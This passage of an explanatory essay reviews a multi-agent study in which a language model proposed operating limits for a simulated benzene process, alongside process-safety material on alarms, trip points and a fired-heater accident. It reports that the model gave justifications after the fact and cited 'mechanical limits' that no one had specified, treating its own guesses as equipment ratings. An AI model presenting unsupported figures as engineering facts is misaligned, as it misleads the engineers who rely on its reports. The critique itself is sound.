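# Checking operating limits proposed by language models in chemical process engineering

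## What operating limits are and who normally sets them

An operating limit is the lowest or highest value allowed for a variable such as a temperature, pressure, flow or level. A chemical plant has hundreds of variables that must stay within such limits. Some limits keep the product pure or the fuel bill down, while others keep a steel tube from bursting. Engineers from several disciplines normally set them, using laboratory tests, calculations, equipment records and years of experience running the plant.

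Language models can now propose operating limits from a short written description of a process. In *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed an upper limit of about 975 K (702 °C), averaged over five attempts, for the outlet temperature of a heater. The heater feeds a hydrodealkylation reactor, where toluene reacts with hydrogen to give benzene and methane. An optimizer used the limit to restrict its search. Who must agree before a plant relies on that number depends on which kind of limit it is meant to be and what happens if it is wrong.

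### Several bounds on one temperature

Most variables have more than one bound. *Operational Limits*, a white paper from Emerson, a large maker of plant automation, describes a single variable with several bounds, each typically with its own owner, range and importance. The table shows how these bounds nest for the temperature of the gas leaving an imaginary heater. All the numbers are invented.

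| Bound | Invented value | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 880–900 K | The plant makes good product and nobody needs to act |
| High alarm | 910 K | An operator looks for the cause and brings the temperature back |
| Safe operating limit | 925 K | Troubleshooting stops and operators carry out a prescribed action, such as cutting the fuel |
| Trip point | 935 K | A separate safety system cuts the fuel without waiting for anyone |
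| Design limit | 950 K | The outlet pipe has reached the hottest condition for which its designers rated it |

The gaps between the rows give the operator time to respond. If the temperature climbs by 3 K a minute, the 15 K between the alarm and the safe operating limit gives the operator five minutes to find the fault. At 10 K a minute, it gives ninety seconds. Limits in the right order can therefore still be useless if they are too close together, so whoever proposes a number for one row has to know how fast the process moves. Lower bounds follow the reverse order, with the alarm above the safe operating limit. For example, a fired heater, in which burners heat tubes full of flowing liquid or gas, needs a minimum flow to carry heat away from the metal.

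Some sites use a different order. Emerson describes automatic action that may begin as the process approaches a safe operating limit, so the trip point is below that limit.

The names vary even more. In the *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), "safe upper and lower limits" means the design limits of the equipment. AIChE's entry *Operating Limits* covers values that usually protect quality or efficiency but may also include the safe limits. "The safe limit" in a file on the imaginary heater could therefore mean 925 K or 950 K. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, in Chemical Processing, reports that auditors still find plants with a single undifferentiated set of limits, and plants that point to their alarm settings instead, although many alarms protect only quality. A language model asked about "the safe limit" could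 use the phrase in any of these senses, so the person checking has to find out which row of the table the number belongs in.

### The optimizer's search bound

An optimizer is a program that tries out values within a set range to find the lowest cost or the highest yield. A search bound is one end of that range. It carries no safety meaning and belongs in none of the rows. An engineer may set it wide on purpose, to see whether hotter operation would pay for a better heater. On the imaginary heater, the optimizer will run just as well with a search bound of 975 K, even though that is 25 K above the design limit of the pipe.

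Confusing an optimizer's bounds with operating limits is dangerous because optimizers often end at the edge of their range. If yield keeps rising with temperature, the optimizer will choose the highest temperature allowed. The upper bound is then active, meaning that moving it changes the answer. When Zeng and colleagues looked for maximum yield, their language-model optimizer settled at 975.0 K, against an upper bound of 975.2 K. Someone who sees only the result sees an optimum supported by a simulation and can't tell that it is almost exactly the proposed bound. The paper also calls its ranges "operating constraints", a phrase that in a plant's own files would suggest that somebody had checked them.

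### Where specialists get the numbers

Setting operating limits for a reactor often starts with measuring the heat of the reaction. *Chemical reactor safety*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a calorimeter that holds its contents at a fixed temperature difference from its jacket. As the reaction gives off heat, the instrument reduces its electrical heating, and the size of the reduction measures the heat of reaction. An adiabatic calorimeter loses very little heat to its surroundings, so chemists use it to study runaways, in which a reaction makes heat faster than the reactor can shed it. Chemical Engineering's *Avoiding Over-Pressurization in Synthesis Reactions* describes a scheme that ranks a process by four temperatures, including the temperature at which a runaway would begin. Some companies employ specialists to set limits, such as a reactive-chemicals specialist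 at Dow, profiled by Purdue University (2022), whose duties include defining safe operating limits.

Mechanical engineers supply the rating of each vessel and pipe, from the manufacturer's documents or a design code. Where vessels are connected, the lowest rating may set the limit for all of them, according to Louisiana Law Blog. The blog also describes a common mistake, in which an operator who never intends to go above 175 psi writes down 180 psi as the safe limit and feels extra safe because the vessel can withstand far more. The 180 psi figure reflects how the operator intends to run the plant rather than what the vessel can withstand.

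Metallurgists and corrosion engineers judge how the metal ages. Davis, in *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, explains that a team usually lists every way in which process conditions could damage the equipment, ranks the risks and sets limits to match. A critical limit requires immediate action because damage could follow quickly, while a standard limit allows more time. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, shows the scheme as coloured zones. In the yellow zone, the equipment may wear out early but nobody is in immediate danger. In the orange zone, at the safe operating limit, operators must bring the equipment back within limits at once, and engineers should then assess whether it is still fit for service.

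In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), specialists from different disciplines work through the plant drawings together, section by section. They ask what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure went wrong, and list the safeguards. This shows which variables need a limit, but it typically does not supply the values, which have to come from equipment and process records, as Chemical Processing notes.

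One accident shows these sources at work on a single heater. In November 2023 a tube burst in a fired heater at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025), the report of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, gives the design temperature of the tube metal as 1,120 °F (878 K). The owner's standard required a high-temperature alarm on the metal at the lowest of three values:

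- the temperature that would leave the tube 100,000 hours of life, which the company later calculated as 1,108 °F
- the temperature at the metal's elastic stress limit, 1,120 °F
- 100 °F above the metal temperature expected at the end of a run, which in the lower part of the heater came to 880 °F (744 K).

The alarm in the lower part of the heater was set at 1,100 °F, only 20 °F below the design limit. The plant had not documented the basis for its limits, and the CSB could not determine how the company had chosen them. The alarm in the upper part was set at 790 °F, probably based on operating history, since an old manual advised staying below 800 °F to keep coke from forming in the tubes.

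The plant had no safe operating limit for the metal temperature. When the readings passed their normal limit, operators followed the procedure and adjusted flow, air and burners for about an hour. They told investigators they continued because no emergency alarm had sounded. The metal reached about 1,700 °F (1,200 K) before the tube burst, and a worker beside the burners suffered third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of his body in the fire. The company later lowered the limit on the temperature of the fluid leaving the tubes. According to CSB, the new alarm would have sounded less than two minutes before the rupture, but the plant allowed operators up to five minutes to respond.

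The Martinez figures also show why nobody can judge 975 K from the number alone. It is the temperature of the fluid leaving a heater, and the tube metal that heats the fluid must be hotter. At 975 K, the Martinez tubes would have been nearly 100 K above their design temperature. This doesn't show that 975 K is wrong, because a hydrodealkylation heater needs tubes made for hotter service, but an engineer would need the particular heater's data sheet before accepting it.

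### Simulators, agents, control and protection

Whether a wrong bound can hurt anyone depends on where it is used. A process simulator is software that solves the material, energy and equilibrium equations for a plant. An engineer enters the feed, temperatures and pressures, and the simulator calculates the plant's output and the heating and cooling required. It will simulate a heater at 975 K without checking whether the tubes can withstand that temperature, unless the model includes their strength.

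A language-model agent is a language model with a role, tools and the ability to act in repeated steps. It might propose a bound, run a simulator, read the result and try again. Schweidtmann (2026), in *Teams of Intelligent Agents*, pictures a group of them working like a project meeting, where a safety agent asks whether a colleague's reactor design breaks a temperature constraint. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains, so the same question can bring a different number the next time. (CISA is the U.S. cybersecurity agency, which wrote the guidance with partner agencies at home and abroad.)

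On 1 December 2026, Emerson (2026) announced new agent functions for Aspen HYSYS, a commercial process simulator. Users can ask about a simulation in ordinary language and get guidance on its results, on property methods and on convergence (getting the equations to settle on a solution). Emerson does not list setting limits among the functions, but an engineer whose simulation does not converge often needs a better range for some variable and will probably ask the agent for one.

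While the plant is running, the control system reads the sensors, compares the readings with their target values and adjusts valves to reduce the difference. It also provides the operators' screens and most of their alarms. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading reaches the trip point. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that one fault does not disable both. But the safety system can respond only to what its sensors measure. At Martinez it monitored for low flow to the heater, but an open valve diverted the flow downstream of the meter, so the meter still showed enough flow. The HAZOP team had considered that valve but had assumed that opening it would send more material towards the heater.

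### Three uses of a proposed bound

The same limit of 975 K can be used in an early design study, given as advice to the operators of a running plant, or set in the control or safety system. The more harm a mistake could do, the more checking the limit needs.

In a design study the plant exists only as a model, so a bound that turns out too high wastes computer time, or some weeks of work on a heater that could not be built from any affordable steel. The process engineer in charge can reasonably accept the number without anyone else's approval, provided the study labels it as a search bound and records its source. But the label can be lost when the study's numbers are copied into data sheets, and a provisional temperature that nobody rechecks can end up in the order for a real heater.

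Operators may act on advice within minutes, on equipment that already has a rating. In July, Emerson (2026) introduced agents for power and water plants that recommend changes while operators "always retain command". That protects the plant only if operators can tell when a recommendation is wrong. The staff at Martinez had full command, including a remote shutdown they did not use, and they relied on the limits and alarms in front of them. The process engineer, the engineers responsible for the equipment and its materials, the process safety engineer and the operations staff should all agree to 975 K before it appears on an operator's screen as a permissible temperature.

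A value inside the control or safety system takes effect without a person acting on it. An alarm set too high does not sound when it should, and a trip point set too high removes an automatic defence on every shift until somebody notices. According to CISA's guidance, language models typically run in a plant's business networks and narrower predictive models run closer to the equipment, so a language model does not usually have a direct route to a trip point. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal reads the guidance as also urging caution about relying first on language models for safety decisions, citing their unpredictability and limited explainability. Before a value is used this way, specialists must agree to it and the plant must put it through management of change, its formal review and approval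 procedure, which is a legal duty in many places. The 975 K could not pass such a review as it stands, because the study behind it involved no physical heater and so had no data sheet or HAZOP.

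## How a language model turns a short description into bounds

The 975 K limit for the heater is the average of five answers that one language model gave to the same question. Zeng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, used o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained to reason through a problem before answering. A conventional optimizer needs a range for every variable it may change, but engineers may not have worked out those ranges for a new process or an old plant under conversion. Zeng and colleagues argue that optimization is impractical without them, and that a language model can supply them from what it learned in training.

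How serious this obstacle is depends on what the ranges are for. If they are only search bounds, a rough guess is often enough. The paper's supporting material gives typical ranges of 800 to 1,000 K for the gas entering the reactor and 300 to 400 K for the separation drums. An engineer could type those into an optimizer in a minute. Establishing a bound with a basis, meaning the test, calculation, equipment record or standard from which somebody derived it, takes far longer. The o3 system produces numbers without a basis, so it saves only the minute of typing, and an engineer would still have to establish the basis.

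### Five agents and a simulator

The study uses a small simulated process. Toluene and hydrogen enter at 303.2 K and 350 kPa, about three and a half times atmospheric pressure. A heater warms them and a reactor converts 75 percent of the toluene to benzene. The products then cool in a flash drum, a vessel that separates a stream into vapour and liquid. A fifth of the vapour leaves the process, and a compressor returns the rest to the start. The liquid passes through a valve to a second flash drum at lower pressure, where benzene boils off and most of the toluene stays behind.

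The method divides the work among five agents. The optimizer may change four variables: the heater's outlet temperature, the temperatures of the two drums, and the pressure drop on the way into the second drum.

1. The context agent reads the description, writes an overview of the process and proposes a lower and an upper bound for each of the four variables. It does this five times, and the system averages the answers.
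2. The parameter agent introduces the user's starting values.
3. The validation agent compares the current values with the averaged bounds.
4. If the values fall inside the bounds, the simulation agent runs the process simulator, an open-source program called IDAES, and records the cost or yield.
5. The suggestion agent looks at the history and proposes a change to each variable, such as 10 K less in the heater and 5 K more in the first drum. If the validation agent has rejected the values, it corrects them.

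The system then repeats the last three steps. Fixed rules determine which agent acts next, but the suggestion agent is instructed to end the search when it judges that no further improvement is possible. A conventional optimizer such as IPOPT, which Zeng and colleagues used for comparison, stops when its equations meet a numerical test. The agent applies no such test, so its last answer may not be the best one within the bounds.

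Only the context agent has any part in setting the bounds. Once it has finished, the other four treat its averaged answer as fixed.

### What the prompt already contained

The context agent's prompt contains two predefined bounds, although the paper's abstract says the framework "eliminates the need for predefined operational bounds." Zeng and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the second drum is "pressure-rated" and that the pressure drop must not exceed 240,000 Pa. A line later, they required the answer to lie between −250,000 and 0 Pa, where the minus sign means a fall in pressure. For one of the four variables, then, the model had to choose a range within limits that people had already set.

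The prompt also rules out "speculative extremes or lab-only conditions" and tells the model to copy any limit that the design basis fixes. Another instruction tells the model not to let the pressure in the second drum affect the heater's temperature range. This looks like a correction to an earlier answer that linked the two, though the paper doesn't explain it. Whoever wrote these instructions already knew a lot about what a sensible answer would look like.

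The two pressure figures differ by 10 kPa, and o3's overview uses the wrong one. It describes the pressure drop as "well within the 250 kPa mechanical limit of the vessel." The stated maximum was 240 kPa, and 250 kPa was the edge of the range for the model's answer. Nobody had specified a mechanical limit, and the study had no vessel, so the number could not have come from a manufacturer's rating.

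A short calculation also casts doubt on the 240 kPa. The liquid starts at 350 kPa, so a drop of 240 kPa leaves the drum at 110 kPa, slightly above atmospheric pressure (about 101 kPa). A drop of 250 kPa leaves it at 100 kPa, a very slight vacuum. The difference between the pressure inside and outside a drum strains its wall, and near atmospheric pressure that difference almost disappears. A limit of 240 kPa therefore makes more sense as a way to keep air from leaking in than as a measure of the drum's strength. An engineer who relied on the overview would look for the number in the wrong place, on the vessel's data sheet.

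The overview gives a similar figure for the heater. It describes the range of 827 to 975 K as below "the metallurgical limit of common furnace tubes", which it gives as about 1,000 K. It doesn't name an alloy, a pressure or a design life for that limit. At least one of the model's five answers had an upper bound above 1,000 K. Even if 1,000 K were correct, the tube metal is hotter than the gas, and gas at 975 K would leave only 25 K for that difference.

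The range of 827 to 975 K in the overview matches the average of the five runs. The model or its developers therefore probably added the explanation after the averaging, in which case it cannot be the reasoning that produced the bounds. It reads as an engineer's justification all the same. (It also has the gas leaving the reactor a few kelvin cooler than it entered, although the reaction gives off heat.)

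### Averaging five answers

The five ranges for the heater came from the same model and the same prompt, but the widest, 773 to 1,023 K, was more than three times as wide as the narrowest, 870 to 950 K. The figures 773, 873 and 1,023 K are round numbers in Celsius (500, 600 and 750 °C). This suggests that o3 was recalling figures from textbooks or articles and converting them, since a calculation for this particular heater would rarely give such round numbers.

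The five ranges have to be combined into one. There are at least three ways to do this, and they give very different results for the heater. In what follows, *L*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are the lower and upper bounds from run *i*. The overlap runs from the highest *L*ᵢ to the lowest *U*ᵢ and contains only temperatures that are in all five ranges. The average runs from the mean of the lower bounds to the mean of the upper bounds. The union runs from the lowest *L*ᵢ to the highest *U*ᵢ and contains every temperature that is in at least one range.

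| Method | Lower bound (K) | Upper bound (K) | Width (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 873 | 950 | 77 |
| Average | 827.2 | 975.2 | 148 |
| Union | 773 | 1,023 | 250 |

Zeng and colleagues used the average of the five runs to reduce random variation. The averaged upper bound, 975.2 K, is higher than three of the five individual upper bounds. The averaged lower bound is 827.2 K, but at least two runs set theirs at 870 K or more. The averaged range therefore includes temperatures at both ends that some runs excluded.

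The first flash drum is a more extreme case. Its averaged range is wide, from about 305 K to 369.6 K, but 330 K was the only temperature that all five runs allowed. One run set 330 K as the maximum and another set it as the minimum. The averaged range doesn't show this disagreement. An engineer who heard two colleagues disagree like that would ask for their reasons. Perhaps one wanted to keep benzene out of the recycled gas and the other wanted to save on cooling.

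Zeng and colleagues present the variation between runs as evidence that their method is robust. Whether the variation is small depends on how far apart the operating limits are. The five upper bounds for their heater differ by up to 73 K. On the imaginary heater described earlier, only 40 K separates the high alarm from the design limit of the pipe, so a disagreement of this size could span the alarm, the safe operating limit, the trip point and the design limit.

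Even a small spread would only show that the model repeats itself. Suppose the correct upper bound is *U* and each run gives

*U*ᵢ = *U* + *b* + *e*ᵢ,

where *b* is an error common to all the runs and *e*ᵢ is a random error that differs from run to run. Averaging five runs divides the typical size of the random error by √5, or about 2.2, if the random errors are independent. It does nothing to *b*. If most of what o3 learned about these heaters concerned tubes of a stronger alloy than the plant has, all five answers would tend to be too high together, and a hundred runs would be no better than five.

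Work on fault diagnosis combines answers differently. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, gave a language model access to small neural networks that identify faults from a plant's sensor readings. When a single network is less than 95 percent confident, the language model is instructed to consult a group of networks and report the alternatives. In one example, the group gave fault 15 a probability of about 30 percent and fault 21 about 29 percent, and the report listed both for the operator to check. The true fault was one of the alternatives, so reporting only the most probable fault would have been wrong.

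The networks in that group also had more reason to differ than five runs of o3, which share all their training. Liang and Sin trained the networks on different parts of the data, and on difficult faults the group was right 73.67 percent of the time, compared with 68.04 percent for a single network. The o3 runs can still serve as a warning, because a variable on which they disagree is a good place to start looking for a source. The five original ranges should therefore stay in the file beside any number the system calculates from them.

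Taking the overlap would be more cautious, but it would not make the bounds correct. Its upper end, 950 K, is the lowest of five unsupported guesses. Additional runs can also shrink the overlap but never widen it. A sixth run with an upper bound of 329 K for the first drum would leave no permissible temperature, even though the drum had not changed. When a bound is meant to protect equipment, averaging is unsuitable in a different way, because it gives equal weight to errors of 25 K in either direction, although a limit that is too high may ruin a tube and one that is too low reduces production somewhat.

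### What the validation agent checks

The validation agent checks whether the proposed temperatures and pressure drop lie inside the averaged bounds, but it doesn't check the bounds themselves. If the context agent had given the heater an upper bound of 1,400 K, the validation agent would have accepted 1,390 K.

In the published example of a search for the lowest cost, the user started the heater at 600 K, and the validation agent rejected the values because 600 K was below the lower bound of 827.2 K. The user's pressure drop of −240,000 Pa, exactly the maximum that the prompt allows, was probably outside the averaged bounds too. The overview gives only rough figures for those bounds, but they can be reconstructed from the grid search, which tried ten evenly spaced values for each variable. Two of its answers for the pressure drop, −68,889 and −89,333 Pa, are 20,444 Pa apart, and nine steps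 of that size fit a range of −212,000 to −28,000 Pa. If that was the range, the validation agent was enforcing the model's guess over the limit that people had supplied.

After a rejection, the suggestion agent moves the values inside the range and the search continues. It cannot report that the range is wrong, even when the simulator's results suggest that it is. An engineer who found that a user's starting temperature was 227 K below the lower bound would probably ask the user where the 600 K came from.

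Researchers also judge later systems by whether a simulation runs. In *From Text to Simulation*, Tian, Du and colleagues (2026) built several agents that turn a written description of a process into a working simulation. They report that the agents improved the simulation convergence rate by 31.1 percent over earlier methods and cut design time by 89 percent compared with experts working by hand. Convergence is useful to a designer, but a simulation can converge just as easily when a heater is running far beyond its design limit.

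### How well the search worked

Zeng and colleagues compared their system with two conventional methods, IPOPT and grid search. IPOPT uses the slopes of the equations to choose which values to try next. Grid search tries every combination of ten values for each of the four variables, which takes 10,000 simulations. They gave each method three tasks: finding the lowest operating cost, the highest yield, and the highest yield per dollar.

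| Objective | Language model, iterations | IPOPT, iterations | Language model, hours | Grid search, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 21 | 35 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| Highest yield | 26 | 81 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Highest yield per dollar | 43 | 46 | 0.33 | 10.5 |

The 31-fold time saving in the abstract is relative to grid search, which is slow by design. The timing results leave out IPOPT. Based on the figures in the table, each iteration with the language model took about 28 seconds, while grid search needed less than 4 seconds per simulation, so most of the 28 seconds was probably spent waiting for o3. If an IPOPT iteration takes no longer than one of the grid search simulations, IPOPT would have finished its 81 iterations in about five minutes, while the language model took twelve minutes despite needing fewer iterations.

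Grid search found the best answer on all three tasks. IPOPT slightly beat the language model on cost and yield per dollar but did worse on yield. The differences were small. For yield per dollar, the language model reached 17.23 mol per dollar and both conventional methods reached 17.62, a gap of about 2 percent. That is a respectable result for a system without a programmed search method. But by 2026 Liang and Sin were citing it more generously, as a system that "outperforms traditional methods" on this process.

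The highest yield from grid search was 17.5 million mol a year, or about 0.55 mol a second. This cannot be the amount of benzene made, because toluene enters the process at only 0.30 mol a second and each molecule of toluene can give at most one molecule of benzene. A reader would have to find out exactly what the figure measures before reusing it or comparing it with a real plant's output.

The system worked with o3 and with o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, but models without reasoning training failed to converge. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may supply better figures or detect the contradiction in the prompt. The results for o3 can't show whether they do, but repeating the five runs with a newer model and looking at the spread would help assess it. Even a better model would be working from the same short description, which doesn't specify an alloy or an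 equipment rating.

Zeng and colleagues ran a preliminary test of a version that took its bounds from external documents instead of from what o3 had learned in training, but it failed to produce a complete set for all the variables. They suggest that the documents' formatting or the search method may have been to blame, and say that no firm conclusion is possible without better industrial documents. A bound taken from a document can at least be checked against the page it came from. In their conclusion, they recommend connecting the agents to process databases and combining them with conventional optimizers, but they don't list review of the bounds by an engineer as a next step.

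### When the optimum lies on a bound

These comparisons don't test the bounds, because all three methods searched inside the ranges o3 proposed. The yield-per-dollar results show how much this restriction matters.

| Variable | Averaged range | Language model | IPOPT | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater outlet (K) | 827.2 to 975.2 | 827.2 | 827.2 | 827.2 |
| First drum (K) | about 305 to 369.6 | 369.0 | 369.6 | 369.6 |
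| Second drum (K) | 306.6 to about 366 | 306.7 | 306.6 | 306.6 |
| Pressure drop (Pa) | −212,000 to −28,000 | −28,000 | −121,039 | −68,889 |

In all three answers, the heater is at its lower bound, the second drum is within 0.1 K of its lower bound, and the first drum is at or just below its upper bound. For IPOPT and grid search, three of the four variables lie on a bound. For the language model, all four lie on a bound or within 1 K of one. The three methods agree on 827.2 K because they all stopped at the same bound, but a reader who saw only the last three columns might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

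The pressure drop, by contrast, hardly affects the result between the values that IPOPT and grid search chose. Those values were more than 50,000 Pa apart, yet both methods reached 17.62 mol per dollar. A moderate error in either pressure-drop bound would therefore not have changed their answers.

Changing the objective to the highest yield moves the heater temperature to the other end of its range and gives the 975.0 K described earlier. In the published search for the lowest cost, the language model settled on 830 K, less than 3 K above the lower bound. In every case the recommended temperature is almost exactly an average of five numbers that o3 produced before the first simulation, and the simulations showed only which end of the range to choose.

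Optimization theory has a measure of how much an active bound matters. If *f*\* is the lowest cost that an optimizer can reach when the heater must stay above a lower bound *L*, then for a small change in the bound

d*f*\*/d*L* = λ,

where λ, called a multiplier, is zero or positive. It is zero when the best answer lies away from the bound. When the bound is active, λ is the extra cost of raising it by one kelvin. IPOPT calculates these multipliers in the course of its work, so an engineer can ask for them along with the answer.

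The way the five runs are combined affects the bounds and the cost, even with the same chemistry and equipment. If Zeng and colleagues had used the overlap of the five runs, the heater's lower bound would have been 873 K instead of 827.2 K, and its upper bound 950 K instead of 975.2 K. Two steps in the published search for the lowest cost allow a rough estimate of the effect on cost. They have the same drum temperatures and pressure drop and differ only in heater temperature. The simulated cost was $601,715 a year at 840 K and $579,186 at 830 K, a difference of about $2,250 a year per kelvin. At that rate, raising the lower bound to 873 K would have made the cheapest permissible operation cost roughly $100,000 a year more in the simulation. Lowering the upper bound would probably have lowered the temperature recommended for highest yield.

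Without a multiplier, the same check takes a few more runs. The engineer moves one bound by, say, 10 K and repeats the optimization. If the answer also moves by the full 10 K, the engineer needs to find out where that bound came from before anyone uses the result. Checking the bound is less urgent if the answer doesn't change. On the yield-per-dollar task, this method would have identified the bounds on both drum temperatures and the heater.

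The model's explanation is a poor substitute for that check. In an extra trial, Zeng and colleagues let the suggestion agent write more freely about how it would reduce the cost. It proposed running the heater near its minimum and keeping both drums at the warm end of their ranges to save on refrigeration. They regard this as sophisticated understanding of the process. The published steps agree with the advice about the heater but give less support to the advice about the drums. At both 830 K and 840 K, the step with the first drum at 330 K cost more than the step with it at 325 K, although other settings also changed slightly.

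The agent also proposed reducing the pressure drop towards what it called "the mechanical minimum (-30 kPa)." The prompt contains no such minimum, and its permitted range extends to zero. The nearest number in the study is −28,000 Pa, at the end of the averaged range. o3 had proposed that bound itself, but the agent's explanation treated it as a property of the equipment.

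## Finding missing limits and tracing each bound to a source

Zeng and colleagues asked o3 for ranges on four variables, and o3 returned four. Someone could correct every number in that answer and still miss a hazard, because the answer doesn't show which other variables need limits. The checker therefore starts from the process and lists everything that needs a limit, compares that list with the model's, and only then asks for the basis of each bound.

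### Listing what needs a limit

The process drawing is the best place to start, and the work goes in this order:

1. For each vessel and stream, write down the temperature, pressure, flow, level and composition.
2. Add the quantities that no valve sets directly, such as the ratio between two flows or the temperature rise across a reactor.
3. Repeat both steps for start-up, shutdown and standby.
4. Beside each entry, write what goes wrong if the value is too high or too low. If nothing does, write that down as well, so that a later reader can tell a decision from an oversight.
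5. Compare the list with the model's. Ask for a basis for every bound on the model's list, and find a limit elsewhere for every entry missing from it.

A HAZOP team will go through step 4 far more thoroughly, but one engineer can do a first version alone.

Counting the degrees of freedom gives a rough test of whether the list is long enough. These are the quantities that somebody has to choose before the equations determine the rest of a plant's steady state. Aráujo, Govatsmark and Skogestad (2006), in their paper on the hydrodealkylation (HDA) process, *Application of Plantwide Control to the HDA Process. I*, give simple rules for the count: one for each feed, compressor and heat exchanger, one for a splitter with two outlets, and one for each extra pressure that somebody sets. Their model of a complete plant, with three distillation columns, has 13. By the same rules, the smaller process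 in Zeng and colleagues' study has at least eight. The optimizer could change four of them, and the description fixed the other four: the two feeds, the share of gas purged and the pressure of the recycled gas.

No limits are missing by that measure, but a plant also needs limits on quantities that result from the settings, and these are easy to overlook. The table compares the complete plant model's limits on these quantities with what the smaller study had for them.

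| Quantity | Limit in Aráujo and colleagues' model | In Zeng and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor inlet temperature | At least 1,150 °F (894 K) | 827.2 to 975.2 K, from o3 |
| Reactor outlet temperature | At most 1,300 °F (978 K) | No limit |
| Hydrogen-to-aromatics ratio at reactor inlet | At least 5 | No limit |
| Reactor inlet pressure | At most 500 psia (3,447 kPa) | Fixed at 350 kPa |
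| Quench outlet temperature | At most 1,150 °F (894 K) | No quench in the process |
| Separator inlet temperature | 95 to 105 °F (308 to 314 K) | 305.6 to 369.6 K for the first drum, from o3 |
| Toluene feed | At most 37.8 mol/s | Fixed at 0.30 mol/s |
| Benzene production | At least 33.4 mol/s | No limit |
| Benzene purity | At least 99.97 percent | No limit |

o3 proposed ranges for two of these nine quantities. The description fixed two more, and one belongs to the quench, a stream of cool liquid that mixes with the hot gas leaving the reactor. Four had no limit at all.

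The missing limit on benzene production helps to explain the study's impossibly high yields. The yield formula uses the flow of benzene at the reactor. Some of that benzene stays in the vapour, returns with the recycled gas and is counted again on the next pass. A warmer first drum leaves more benzene in the vapour, which is probably why all three search methods set the drum's temperature at or just below its upper bound when maximising yield. A minimum on the benzene leaving as product would have exposed the problem.

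Experienced engineers miss limits too. The 2006 model allowed only a trace of benzene in the light gas from the first distillation column and set no lower limit on that column's condenser temperature. In *Application of Plantwide Control to the HDA Process. II*, de Aráujo, Hori and Skogestad (2007) reported that this specification led to cryogenic conditions, with the gas at about −84 °F (209 K) in their stream table. They replaced the specification with a condenser temperature of 77 °F (298 K), which a plant can reach with cooling water or air. The equations have a solution at either temperature, so an engineer would find the mistake only by asking how the condenser would get that cold.

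### Why separate ranges are not enough

Even a complete list can mislead if every entry is a separate range. Zeng and colleagues wrote their optimization problem with one range for each variable:

*x*ᵢᴸ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢᵁ, for *i* = 1 to 4.

With two variables, such ranges enclose a rectangle, and with three they enclose a box. Engineers use the word "box" for any number of variables. A safe region rarely has that shape, because most hazards depend on several variables together. The general way to write such a limit is

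*g*(*x*) ≤ 0,

where *x* stands for all the variables at once and *g* is any formula that combines them. The paper's supporting material includes this form in its description of IPOPT, but the problem that the agents solved contains only the box.

The hydrogen ratio shows the difference. Aromatics here means benzene, toluene and diphenyl, a by-product made from two benzene molecules. If *H* is the flow of hydrogen into the reactor and *A* the flow of aromatics, a ratio of at least 5 means

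*g* = 5*A* − *H* ≤ 0.

At the optimum that Aráujo and colleagues found, *A* is about 45.5 mol/s and *H* about 228 mol/s, exactly on the limit. If an engineer or a language model proposed plausible ranges around those values, such as 40 to 50 mol/s for the aromatics and 200 to 250 mol/s for the hydrogen, half of the permitted combinations would break the rule, because the line *H* = 5*A* is a diagonal of the rectangle that the ranges form. A validation agent that compares each flow with its own range would accept even the worst combination, 200 mol/s of hydrogen and 50 mol/s of aromatics, where the ratio is 4, below the minimum of 5.

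One repair is to give the optimizer the formula itself, which keeps the whole safe region available. The other is to shrink the box until its worst corner satisfies the formula, which here means at most 45 mol/s of aromatics and at least 225 mol/s of hydrogen. The smaller box is safe with respect to coking, but it excludes half of the safe combinations in the original box. Operators may still prefer it because two separate limits are easier to follow than a formula.

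Testing the corners is a quick way to find out whether a box needs repair. Four variables give 16 corners and 13 variables give 8,192. The test is reliable only if increasing a variable either always worsens a given hazard or always reduces it. If the worst case lies between the ends of a range, the test will miss it.

### A ratio that the process cannot reach

Aráujo and colleagues require the ratio of 5 to prevent coking, the build-up of solid carbon on hot surfaces. Nobody asked o3 for a ratio, and a short material balance shows the effect of this omission.

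Toluene enters the process at 0.30 mol/s and the reactor converts 75 percent of it, which uses 0.225 mol/s of hydrogen. The hydrogen feed is 0.30 mol/s, so the remaining 0.075 mol/s has to leave in the purge. The purge takes a fifth of the vapour, so the vapour must carry 0.375 mol/s of hydrogen, of which 0.30 mol/s returns to the reactor. With the fresh feed, the reactor receives 0.60 mol/s of hydrogen for 0.30 mol/s of toluene, a ratio of 2. This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that no benzene or toluene returns with the gas and no hydrogen dissolves in the liquid.

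No setting of the four variables can therefore bring the ratio near 5. Reaching 5 would require changing a number that the description fixed. Raising the hydrogen feed from 0.30 to 0.48 mol/s would be enough. Cutting the purge from 20 percent to about 6 percent would also work, but methane would then accumulate and the compressor would have to move about four times as much gas.

A ratio of 2 may be right for some hydrodealkylation plants. The figure of 5 is for a model without a catalyst, at about ten times the pressure in Zeng and colleagues' process, and Aráujo and colleagues cite no test of that figure. The difference is still large enough that an engineer should settle which ratio applies before studying the heater's temperature to the nearest kelvin.

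Raising the required ratio from 5 to 5.5 also lowered yearly profit in the complete plant model by about $108,000, or 2.3 percent. Whoever runs such a plant therefore has a financial reason to argue for a lower ratio, and that argument can be settled only if the file contains the basis for the original number.

### Tracing the heater's range

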